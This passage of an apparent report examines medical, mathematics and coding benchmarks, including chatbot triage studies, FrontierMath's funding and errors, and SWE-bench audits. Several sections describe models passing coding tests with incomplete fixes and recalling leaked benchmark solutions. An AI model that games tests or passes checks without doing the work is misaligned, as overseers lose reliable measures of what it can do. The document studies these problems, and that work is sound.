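|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave incomplete or wrong information and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Riddle reports that two participants described the same dangerous headache. The one who called it the worst headache ever was told to go to the emergency room, and the other was told to take aspirin and stay home.

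The table shows why a better exam score might not help users much. Users identified conditions at most 36 percent as often as the models did alone ($34.5/94.9$). If the models alone had identified every condition and that ratio had stayed the same, users would have gained less than two percentage points. Most of the room for improvement is in the conversation, for instance in whether the model asks about symptoms that the person didn't think to mention. Users aren't solely responsible for choosing the wrong course of action, because the models also got it wrong in almost half the cases when given the full scenario.

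OpenAI replied that the study had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since corrected some of the problems. GPT-4o did score far below o3 on HealthBench. But HealthBench supplies the conversation, so a higher score doesn't show that people now give the chatbot the necessary information. Showing that would require another trial with a current model. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) quotes Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, calling for tests with real users before release, much like the trials required for medicines.

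### ChatGPT Health and the emergency room

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT that can connect to people's health data. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing it. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The researchers wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a friend had played down the symptoms. For each of the 960 answers, ChatGPT Health, then running on a version of GPT-5-mini, had to choose a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

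ChatGPT Health chose something less urgent than D in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies, or 52 percent. Many news reports led with this figure, but all 64 answers came from four cases about two conditions. Of the 33 errors, 28 were about a worsening asthma attack and five were about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The researchers also tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Including these in the main test would have lowered the error rate to 17 percent (33 of 192), so the outside researchers' figure depends on their choice of cases as much as a developer's does.

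An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios", because health conversations in ChatGPT don't usually go that way. Researchers in Australia have since examined this objection. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the original cases through six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, changing only the wording of the case or the form of the answer. These are the error rates on the same four emergency cases:

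| Wording of the case | Model picks a letter | Model answers freely |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 21% | 50% |

OpenAI was right that the format matters a lot, though the most natural format gave the worst score. Every "error" in the 50 percent was advice to see a doctor soon. A typical answer told the diabetic patient to check their blood sugar, get seen today, and go straight to the emergency department if the reading was high. Two language models acting as judges had to reduce that plan to one letter, and they often chose C, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A real patient could have checked their blood sugar and written back, but the test ended after one message.

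Some of the disagreement is between doctors. Three physicians at Mount Sinai agreed closely on the correct letters, but a physician who reviewed a sample of answers for the Australian team thought C was appropriate for the asthma case without test results. In every format, most of the models' answers for that case were below D.

The Australian study used the general models, not ChatGPT Health, so it can't show that the product was safe. It also doesn't affect another of Mount Sinai's findings. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when someone mentions suicide. For one patient who had thought about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only the symptoms, and in none when the message also included normal blood test results. The answer format can't explain the difference because it was the same in both cases.

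ChatGPT Health may have changed since January. OpenAI began offering the feature to adult users across the United States on 23 July 2026. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a later independent test of ordinary chatbots on lung problems, found that ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that wasn't urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk answers, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. With so few answers, the true rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 percent. Chatbots may also report high confidence when they get an emergency wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the models underestimated 23 emergencies and rated their confidence as high every time.

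### Different tests, different abilities

OpenAI reports that its models write better answers than doctors on HealthBench, while the Oxford team reports that chatbots didn't help the public. These findings can both be true because the AI had a different task in each test.

| Test | Who supplies the facts | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | A finished conversation | A reply that meets doctors' criteria |
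| Microsoft's diagnosis test | A model with the full case file | The right disease |
| Mount Sinai's triage test | A complete written case | The right level of urgency, in one letter |
| Oxford trial | A member of the public | The person's own decision |

HealthBench resembles the situation of a doctor who types in a careful summary and can judge the reply, while the Oxford trial is closer to that of someone alone at night with a bad headache. It is a mistake to use a score from the first situation as evidence about the second, much as Epic's figures for its sepsis alert were weak evidence of how it performed for patients whom doctors hadn't yet suspected of having sepsis. Even the Oxford trial used invented scenarios, and none of the four tests followed real patients to see whether they got better.

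### A suicide-risk test with no product attached

Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the mental-health company Spring Health, built *VERA-MH* to check how safely chatbots respond to people who may be thinking about suicide. To test whole conversations without large numbers of volunteers, it uses a language model to play the user, following one of 100 descriptions that clinicians helped to write. Thirty of these simulated users are at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. Each has two conversations with the chatbot, of up to 30 turns.

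A second model then rates each conversation by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no. The questions cover five areas, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it and guided the person to human help. Each area gets its own rating, from best practice to high potential for harm, and there is no overall score. A chatbot therefore can't make up for missing a suicidal user by being friendly, as it might under HealthBench's formula. In a separate validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), the team compared the model's ratings with clinicians' ratings. Agreement between clinicians was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the model's ratings matched theirs about as closely.

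Belli and colleagues point out that, unlike HealthBench Professional, their test wasn't released alongside a model or product. That removes the most obvious motive to choose flattering questions. They also published the code and invited comments for 60 days before settling the design. Spring Health still has an interest in how people see mental-health chatbots. Belli and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer could train on the published descriptions or report only its best run. The test costs about $220 per chatbot, so an independent group could easily repeat it to check the results.

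Two weaknesses of the test are harder to fix. It covers only the chatbot's text, so it would have missed the erratic crisis banner in ChatGPT Health. It also relies on simulated users, and the Oxford researchers concluded that simulated conversations had failed to predict what went wrong with real people. Belli and colleagues accept that it isn't clear what a realistic conversation should look like.

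### What doctors make of the claims

Doctors who have commented on these studies tend to judge the tools separately from the claims made for them. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco told Riddle that he encourages patients to use chatbots because care is expensive and hard to get. Adam Rodman, who studies AI at Harvard Medical School, recommends them for preparing for an appointment or understanding one afterwards, but advises against using them to decide whether something is an emergency. Rebecca Payne, a family doctor and the medical lead on the Oxford trial, said that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician".

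Researchers call most clearly for testing by someone other than the developer. Isaac Kohane of Harvard, who had no part in the ChatGPT Health study, said in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that independent evaluation "should be routine, not optional". Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need a safety evaluation before it goes on sale, as medical devices do.

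These are the opinions of a few doctors, most of whom study AI, and none says that a company's benchmark changed their mind. OpenAI writes in the summary of *HealthBench Professional* that millions of clinicians use ChatGPT to support their work. But as with the hospital software, use is weak evidence of trust, and some of these clinicians may never have heard of HealthBench.

Wachter's case for chatbots also depends on comparing their advice with no advice, or with what a patient might hear from a distant cousin. In the Oxford trial, the chatbots of the time had no advantage over whatever people would normally use, including a search engine.

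## Mathematicians, FrontierMath and famous problems as tests

Disagreements about grading are rarer in mathematics than in medicine. Two doctors can reasonably differ over how soon a patient needs help, but a calculation has one correct answer, and a computer can check each step of a fully written-out proof. Mathematicians have argued more about who saw the questions beforehand and whether the number of problems solved is the right measure.

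### Who owned FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems that could take a specialist hours or days to solve. More than 60 mathematicians wrote them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. To prevent leaks, Epoch had the writers sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to email the problems or type them into online editors. The best models of the time solved about 2 percent of the problems.

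On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored over 25 percent on FrontierMath. That day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of its paper. Until then, neither organisation had said publicly that OpenAI was paying for the benchmark.

Epoch AI later disclosed the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the questions and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 problems, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Google and Anthropic therefore couldn't study the problems as OpenAI could.

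A verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training its models on the material. Outsiders could not check whether the company kept to it. One contributor pointed out that a written promise would have the same weakness, and that developers often don't notice when they are training on test data.

### What o3's 25 percent measured

There is little evidence that o3 had memorised the answers. OpenAI said it hadn't used FrontierMath data to guide the model's development, and the mathematicians had begun writing problems only about three months before the announcement. OpenAI also had a reason to keep the answers out of the model's training, since its researchers would learn nothing from a benchmark that the model had memorised.

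But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it. It can run the test on every experimental version and keep the changes that raise the score. This can make the score a less reliable measure of ability, an example of Goodhart's law, though more slowly than training on the test would. A rival that gets only one result for each finished model can't select changes this way.

A held-out set can expose such fitting, but Epoch was still finalising its set when it explained the terms, so the December score had not been checked against it. With only 50 problems, a score of 25 percent would also have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Because OpenAI would have the questions, it could in principle pay mathematicians to work out the solutions.

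According to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025), Epoch published its own FrontierMath results for o3 on 18 April 2025. The model scored around 10 percent. The previous December, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said that o3 got over 25 percent "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing power for each answer. A press report carried by Business Ghana called that figure a likely upper bound, achieved with more computing than the released model used, and said OpenAI's published results had also included a lower score. Epoch suggested other possible reasons for the gap, including different software around the model and different problems. OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180, while Epoch used 290.

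The choice of problems probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A score of 25 percent on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set included those 180, the same 45 answers would have given o3 at least 15.5 percent (45 of 290), even if it had failed every added problem. Some of the difference probably came from computing power or software. As with Meta's Maverick, customers couldn't use the system that earned the famous score, although Chen did mention the special settings when he announced it.

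A single percentage also concealed how hard the solved problems were. About a quarter of FrontierMath was at the level of a mathematics olympiad, half was harder, and a quarter was hard enough to occupy an expert for weeks. Epoch's lead mathematician said that of the problems models had solved so far, about 40 percent came from the easiest tier and 10 percent from the hardest. If o3's correct answers were divided in the same way, a score of 25 percent would break down like this:

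| Tier | Share of the benchmark | Share of correct answers | Implied score in the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 (hardest) | 25% | 10% | 10% |

Solving even 10 percent of the hardest problems would have been impressive in 2024. But the benchmark was famous for those problems, and many people who read the headline would have assumed that o3 had solved a quarter of them.

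### What the contributors weren't told

Epoch could have treated its contributors badly even if o3's score was fair. Mathematicians had unknowingly written questions for a company that could use them to improve its models. Critics argued that some had probably joined to provide an independent warning of dangerous progress, and would have refused if they had known who would receive their work.

The contract only partly explains why Epoch did not disclose OpenAI's sponsorship earlier. It barred Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without permission, which Epoch requested before the November launch and received shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch could still have told all contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but it told only some of them. It has since admitted that it should have been more systematic and negotiated harder for the right to be open about the sponsorship.

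At least one contributor wasn't surprised. This mathematician wrote that it had been obvious from the beginning, to anyone reading between the lines, that the project had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was the natural guess. The mathematician had drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it, and later thought staying had been the right decision. Nobody appears to have surveyed the other contributors, so it isn't known how many would have refused to take part.

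Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now states near the top that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. This disclosure helps readers interpret scores, but it doesn't give OpenAI's rivals equal access.

### Errors in the problems and a score of 97.6 percent

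Epoch later added a fourth tier of 50 research-level problems, also with OpenAI's support. In May 2026 Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42 percent of the 350 problems, with 135 repaired and 12 removed.

Some earlier scores were therefore probably too low, since a model that solved a faulty problem correctly could still lose the point. Secrecy may have helped the errors survive. Epoch has published only 12 of the problems, so few outsiders could have noticed a mistake in the rest. (The old mistakes might even be useful for detecting leaks, because a model that had memorised the original solutions would repeat them.)

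In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98. The tier now has 43 problems, two of them public, and 40 correct answers out of the 41 private ones would give that score. Later that month, a Chinese technology report by henry (2026), *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, said that Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI system had yet solved.

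OpenAI's privileged access matters less for judging its models' ability than it did in 2024, because they have since solved problems whose answers nobody knew. It still matters for comparing companies, although a test can measure little more once the leading model misses only one question.

### Unsolved problems and the Fields medallists

Unsolved problems are attractive as tests because nobody can leak their answers. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that it had tried an unreleased model on a collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model disproved a well-known conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI confirmed in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, that it regularly evaluates models on open research problems during development. On 8 September it announced a solution to the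 Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids and is one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration against this use of mathematics. Terence Tao, one of the 25, writes in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that the declaration came out of about a week of discussion among them.

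The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields, but they object to companies using those problems as a benchmark. They describe famous problems as landmarks by which mathematicians could judge how well they understood an area. For generations, anyone who solved one had to find new ideas, and colleagues then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. A solution was a reliable sign of understanding because people could not reach one without it.

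An AI system can produce the proof without anyone going through that process. The declaration argues that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for insight, so pursuing solutions alone can damage the insight they used to indicate. The signatories see this risk when companies rush to announce results without isolating the new ideas or properly crediting earlier work. Students may also lose training if a machine first solves the problems their supervisors chose to develop their skills. The ideas in a proof may never become part of mathematics unless people are willing to study them and pass them on.

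This argument concerns construct validity, applied to a whole science. Solved problems can remain a good measure of a model's problem-solving ability while becoming a poor measure of progress in mathematics. Better testing wouldn't resolve this objection. If a neutral host ran a sealed competition on open problems and published every attempt, it would answer most complaints about FrontierMath, but the medallists would probably like it even less, because it would encourage companies to produce more proofs, faster.

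The declaration warns that mass production "could" destroy fertile ground, but it doesn't try to measure the damage. Only a few months had passed since the first major AI solutions, so there was little to measure. The declaration also doesn't propose another way to judge success.

### Replies from Nguyen, Doğan and Gowers

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted that the objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Researchers routinely use theorems they haven't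 fully understood, so he sees machine-checked proofs as another tool for them.

Nguyen compares famous problems to finding longitude, which once attracted great scientific effort and large rewards and which GPS now does. The comparison works for someone who only needs to use a theorem, but less well for the profession, because engineers understand how GPS finds a position, whereas there might be nobody who understands a published proof. The same is true of the finite groups example, in which different people understood different parts. Nguyen also works for a company competing in this race, though that doesn't make his history wrong.

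M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, criticises the declaration on different grounds on the same page. He agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that mathematicians built the institutions that reward results. Departments count papers, and young researchers hear "publish or perish" before their careers begin. He finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very good at what universities have rewarded for decades, and he thinks 25 Fields medallists wasted a chance to push for different rewards. His objection does not refute their account of the problem, but it shifts part of the responsibility from the companies to the profession.

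Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but declined to sign. In Gowers (2026), *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, he recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He wrote down differences between successive cubes, then differences between those differences:

| Step | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
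| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences again | 12, 18, 24 |
| And again | 6, 6 |

He noticed that repeated differences of $n$th powers always end in a constant row of $n!$ (for cubes, $3! = 6$). This didn't prove the theorem, but he understood the subject much better when a teacher reached it years later. The story supports the medallists' point that people learn from working on a problem even if they fail.

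Gowers disagrees with them about what mathematicians want. He describes a spectrum from people who seek understanding in order to solve problems to people who solve problems in order to understand. The declaration could be read as saying that only the second attitude is correct, and he doesn't want to tell a large share of his profession, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. If he is right, "misalignment" doesn't describe some mathematicians' situation well. Those who mainly want to solve problems have the same goal as the company, and their difficulty is that the company solves the problems first.

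He discloses that he has contacts in OpenAI's mathematics group and gets early, free access to some of its models, but has never taken payment from the company. These ties could bias him in OpenAI's favor. He could also be biased against language models, because their success has removed one of the main reasons for the work of his own group, which tries to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it.

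Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, addresses the question the declaration leaves open. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), he proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", much as mathematicians have traditionally received it for a new proof. This would reward something closer to the stated goal but would be much harder to score, because no program can certify that an explanation is illuminating, and AI systems may learn to write convincing ones.

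### OpenAI's October releases

OpenAI responded mainly by changing how it publishes results. On 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, it said it was working with an independent group of advisers and that one internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. On 6 October it released results on 372 problems.

That release lets readers check OpenAI against a list of complaints about such announcements. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, takes four of the complaints from a 2026 lecture by Tao and adds a fifth. The first is that companies announce successes and not failures, which leaves readers with "a numerator without a denominator". The right-hand column below draws on OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and on *On mass-produced math* by Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026).

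| Complaint | What OpenAI provided on 6 October |
|---|---|
| Failures go unreported | The number of problems attempted, about 4,000 |
| The cost is unknown | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result |
| The amount of human help is unclear | The prompts for ten results |
| The overlap with earlier work is unclear | A promise of better citations in future releases |
| Nobody compares models on the same problems | Results from one internal model |

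The model produced results for 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted, or about 9 percent, whereas an earlier announcement had given a rate of 45 percent. OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 6 percent of all the problems attempted. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, each published result required about 32 hours of computing ($3 \times 4000/372$) rather than three. The results are still remarkable, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the number of attempts, which makes its success rate look worse.

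Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the formal statement expresses the original problem. One of the most important results greatly narrowed the region where the Riemann hypothesis, then still open, could fail. Its formal statement is easy to check because it is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in mathematics at this level.

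On 26 October OpenAI moved closer to the medallists' position. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to study three new results. It thereby accepted that producing a proof is not enough for understanding, and it had already promised to fund workshops and conferences on AI results. But it didn't give up the practice that the declaration attacks. Its 6 October post described continued evaluation of internal models on mathematics as important.

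The new approach also leaves much of the work to others. In *Community and Company*, the researcher Huiberts objects to what companies publish after testing their models on open problems, though not to the testing itself. She thinks whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and to credit the ideas that aren't, and that OpenAI's release contained errors and poor attributions. She adds that experts using OpenAI's public models could probably have obtained many of the same results and written them up properly if the company hadn't published first.

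### Tests that mathematicians set

Some mathematicians have written their own tests, such as First Proof, which publishes batches of research-level problems. OpenAI released its attempts at the first batch in early 2026. In a February roundup, Anthropic (2026) concluded that AI evaluation would have to move on from solving problems to finding out which ones are worth solving. The medallists wrote something similar seven months later.

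*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model solved six or seven of the ten problems in the second batch. The count is probably uncertain because one proof was borderline. FrontierMath avoids such cases by asking for answers that a program can check, but a model can then get full marks for a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. With only ten problems in the batch, a model with that score might solve anywhere from about 30 to 90 percent of similar problems. The result also dates from June, before OpenAI had begun training the model that solved Navier–Stokes.

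Epoch AI has changed who chooses the questions for a newer benchmark. According to *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians propose open problems that have resisted serious attempts, and an editorial board decides whether they are interesting enough. A computer must be able to verify the solutions, which makes large-scale testing possible but excludes questions whose best answer would be a new theory or a clearer explanation. The test therefore still can't measure what the medallists care about most.

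For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester chose 68 problems for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were open in August 2026. Five AI systems each had $300 per problem, worked without human help and had to deliver their solutions in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), and the others solved none. With so few successes, Astra's true rate on such problems could be anything from below 1 to about 10 percent. The result isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 9 percent, which came from a stronger model on different problems, most of them without a complete Lean proof. The advantage of the Erdős test is that Bloom fixed the list beforehand, so the score includes every failure.

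### Confidence in the models, distrust of the companies

The medallists don't doubt that the models are good at mathematics. In the terms that Mayer and colleagues use for trust, the reactions in mathematics show that belief in the systems' ability has grown while belief in the companies' good will has declined, although the two often change together.

Tao is the clearest example of this change. He had been optimistic about AI in mathematics for years and appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before the declaration. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that by September Tao was calling it "that infamous advertisement". His written complaint was that companies were increasingly racing to build powerful autonomous systems whatever their value to society, not that a score was inflated.

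Many others seem to share the concern. The declaration had more than 7,200 signatures within five days, although people who disagreed had no list to sign, and the signatures don't show which of the declaration's arguments persuaded people. People outside the field may react differently. In *AI-assisted science*, the blogger Reece (2026) wrote that he had spent an hour reading about OpenAI's late October results and couldn't understand them, but that "the trajectory of progress is clear". A famous problem is very effective advertising for such readers, because they can recognise its importance without being able to judge the solution.

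At least some of the mathematicians' distrust predated the Navier–Stokes announcement. Another group of critics, the Association for Human Mathematics, launched in the same week as the announcement, but its founders had begun organising earlier. Naomi Sweeting of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an early signatory of the declaration, told Howlett that the feeling had "been building for a while".

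## Coding benchmarks and what programmers accept

Programmers, like mathematicians who use Lean, can make a computer check a model's work. They write tests, small programs that run part of the software and compare the result with the correct one. But tests cover only the cases the programmer thought of, while a Lean proof covers every case. Code that passes all of a project's tests can still contain a bug or be written in a way that nobody wants to maintain.

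### How SWE-bench scores a change

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each problem begins with an issue, such as a user's bug report, from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its code, have already accepted a fix. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own solution.

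The benchmark then runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the change solves the issue. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass if the change hasn't broken anything else. The model never sees the tests, and it gets credit only if all of them pass.

These tests come from the original fix, so they sometimes reject other solutions that work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where one setting had no effect. The project fixed this by warning users that the setting did nothing, and the test required the exact wording of that warning. The issue didn't mention a warning, but a model that made the setting work instead would have failed.

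OpenAI tried to remove flawed problems from SWE-bench with the help of 93 Python programmers. Three of them independently rated each of 1,699 randomly chosen problems for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and OpenAI dropped a problem if any of the three found a serious fault. This removed 68.3 percent of the problems and left about 540, from which OpenAI and the SWE-bench team chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

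GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, solved 33.2 percent of the new set, compared with 16 percent of the old one. Readers might suspect a developer whose changes to a test double its own model's score. But OpenAI was using the benchmark to watch for dangerous levels of autonomy, which a test that understated models' abilities would have hidden. Scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so the increase didn't come only from removing hard problems. OpenAI published all the programmers' ratings so that outsiders could check its choices.

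### The audit of February 2026

SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in model launch announcements. By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9 percent and was rising slowly, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the remaining problems were responsible for the slow progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them.

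| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Number (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details that the description leaves open | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

The 59.4 percent amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the 500 in the whole benchmark. In one of them, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

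If nobody could solve those 82 problems fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84 percent, and the best models were already close to it. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of these, it mentioned an option that the tests required but the issue didn't, and correctly identified the option as part of a later version of the software. The model had apparently learned about the fix in training.

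To look for more leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. Each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its identification number. OpenAI did not publish how many problems had leaked, so nobody can use the audit to correct the old scores.

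OpenAI's audit covered only problems that o3 tended to fail, so its reviewers could find many tests that reject good code but few that accept bad code.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. On the 731 public problems in SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that benchmark as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that human reviewers judged 34.1 percent of the problems broken, while a review led by AI agents classified 27.4 percent as broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

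The model passed 80.3 percent of the problems, and by the human reviewers' count 34.1 percent were broken, so at least 14 percent were broken and passed anyway. Some had tests so thin that an incomplete fix was enough, and this was the fault reviewers named most often in 9.4 percent of all problems. To pass the other broken problems, the model must have guessed what the tests required or remembered it.

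### Changes that pass the tests and fail the review

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied the error that OpenAI's first audit was likely to miss. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by five AI models. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it into main means accepting it into the official code.) Nearly all of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests.

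METR did not tell the maintainers which changes came from AI. It mixed in 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers approved only 68 percent of those. METR used this figure as a baseline, so a model with an approval rate of 34 percent would get an adjusted rate of 50 percent.

METR reports the average gap between tests and maintainers as 34.9 percentage points before this adjustment and 24.2 after it. Those two numbers imply roughly the following averages for the five models:

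| Standard | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| The change passes the tests | 58% |
| A maintainer would accept it | 23% |
| A maintainer would accept it, after the adjustment | 34% |

By these averages, maintainers would reject about four in ten of the changes that pass, even after the adjustment. METR estimates roughly half. The 68 percent baseline is uncertain because it comes from 47 changes, which gives it a margin of error of about 13 points either way. METR's own margins don't include this uncertainty. The gap would still be large at either end of that range, shrinking to about 16 points if the true rate were 55 percent and growing to about 30 if it were 81 percent.

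Some objections were about style, such as wordy code that ignored the project's conventions. In more serious cases, maintainers found changes that had passed every test but failed to solve the issue or broke another part of the software.

METR also converted the results into the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, this came to about 50 minutes if the tests decide and eight minutes if the maintainers do. (METR considers the exact lengths unstable but the large difference between them solid.)

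The models had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can revise a change after reviewers comment on it. METR also thinks better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. So it concludes only that a score of 60 percent on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean a model can resolve 60 percent of real issues, not that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, and its successors may do better with maintainers too.

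### FrontierCode and the company behind it

Having maintainers read every answer is slow and expensive. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to build maintainers' judgement into an automatic test. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the maintainer listed what a good solution must do and marked some items as blockers, meaning they would not accept a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the listed items it satisfies.

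Ordinary tests check some of the items. For others, the model must write its own tests, which must fail on the old code to show they can detect the bug. Another language model grades qualities such as readability. It can also adapt the project's tests to a solution that uses different names, which deals with the `get_annotation` problem.

One task asks for a single function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The user would see the same text, so a test of the output would pass. The maintainer made this a blocker because if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place.

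In October 2026 Cognition released a second generation with larger tasks from more projects. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares eight models on the old and new versions, including these five:

| Model | Old version (1.1) | New version (2.0) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
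| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |

The comparison came out two weeks before Claude Fable 5.2, which is better at coding than its predecessor, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The share of Opus 5.5's changes that a maintainer would merge is at least as high as its top score of 45.5 percent, because a solution that clears every blocker can still lose points on other items. If acceptable solutions earned 90 percent of the points on average, about 51 percent of its solutions would be acceptable.

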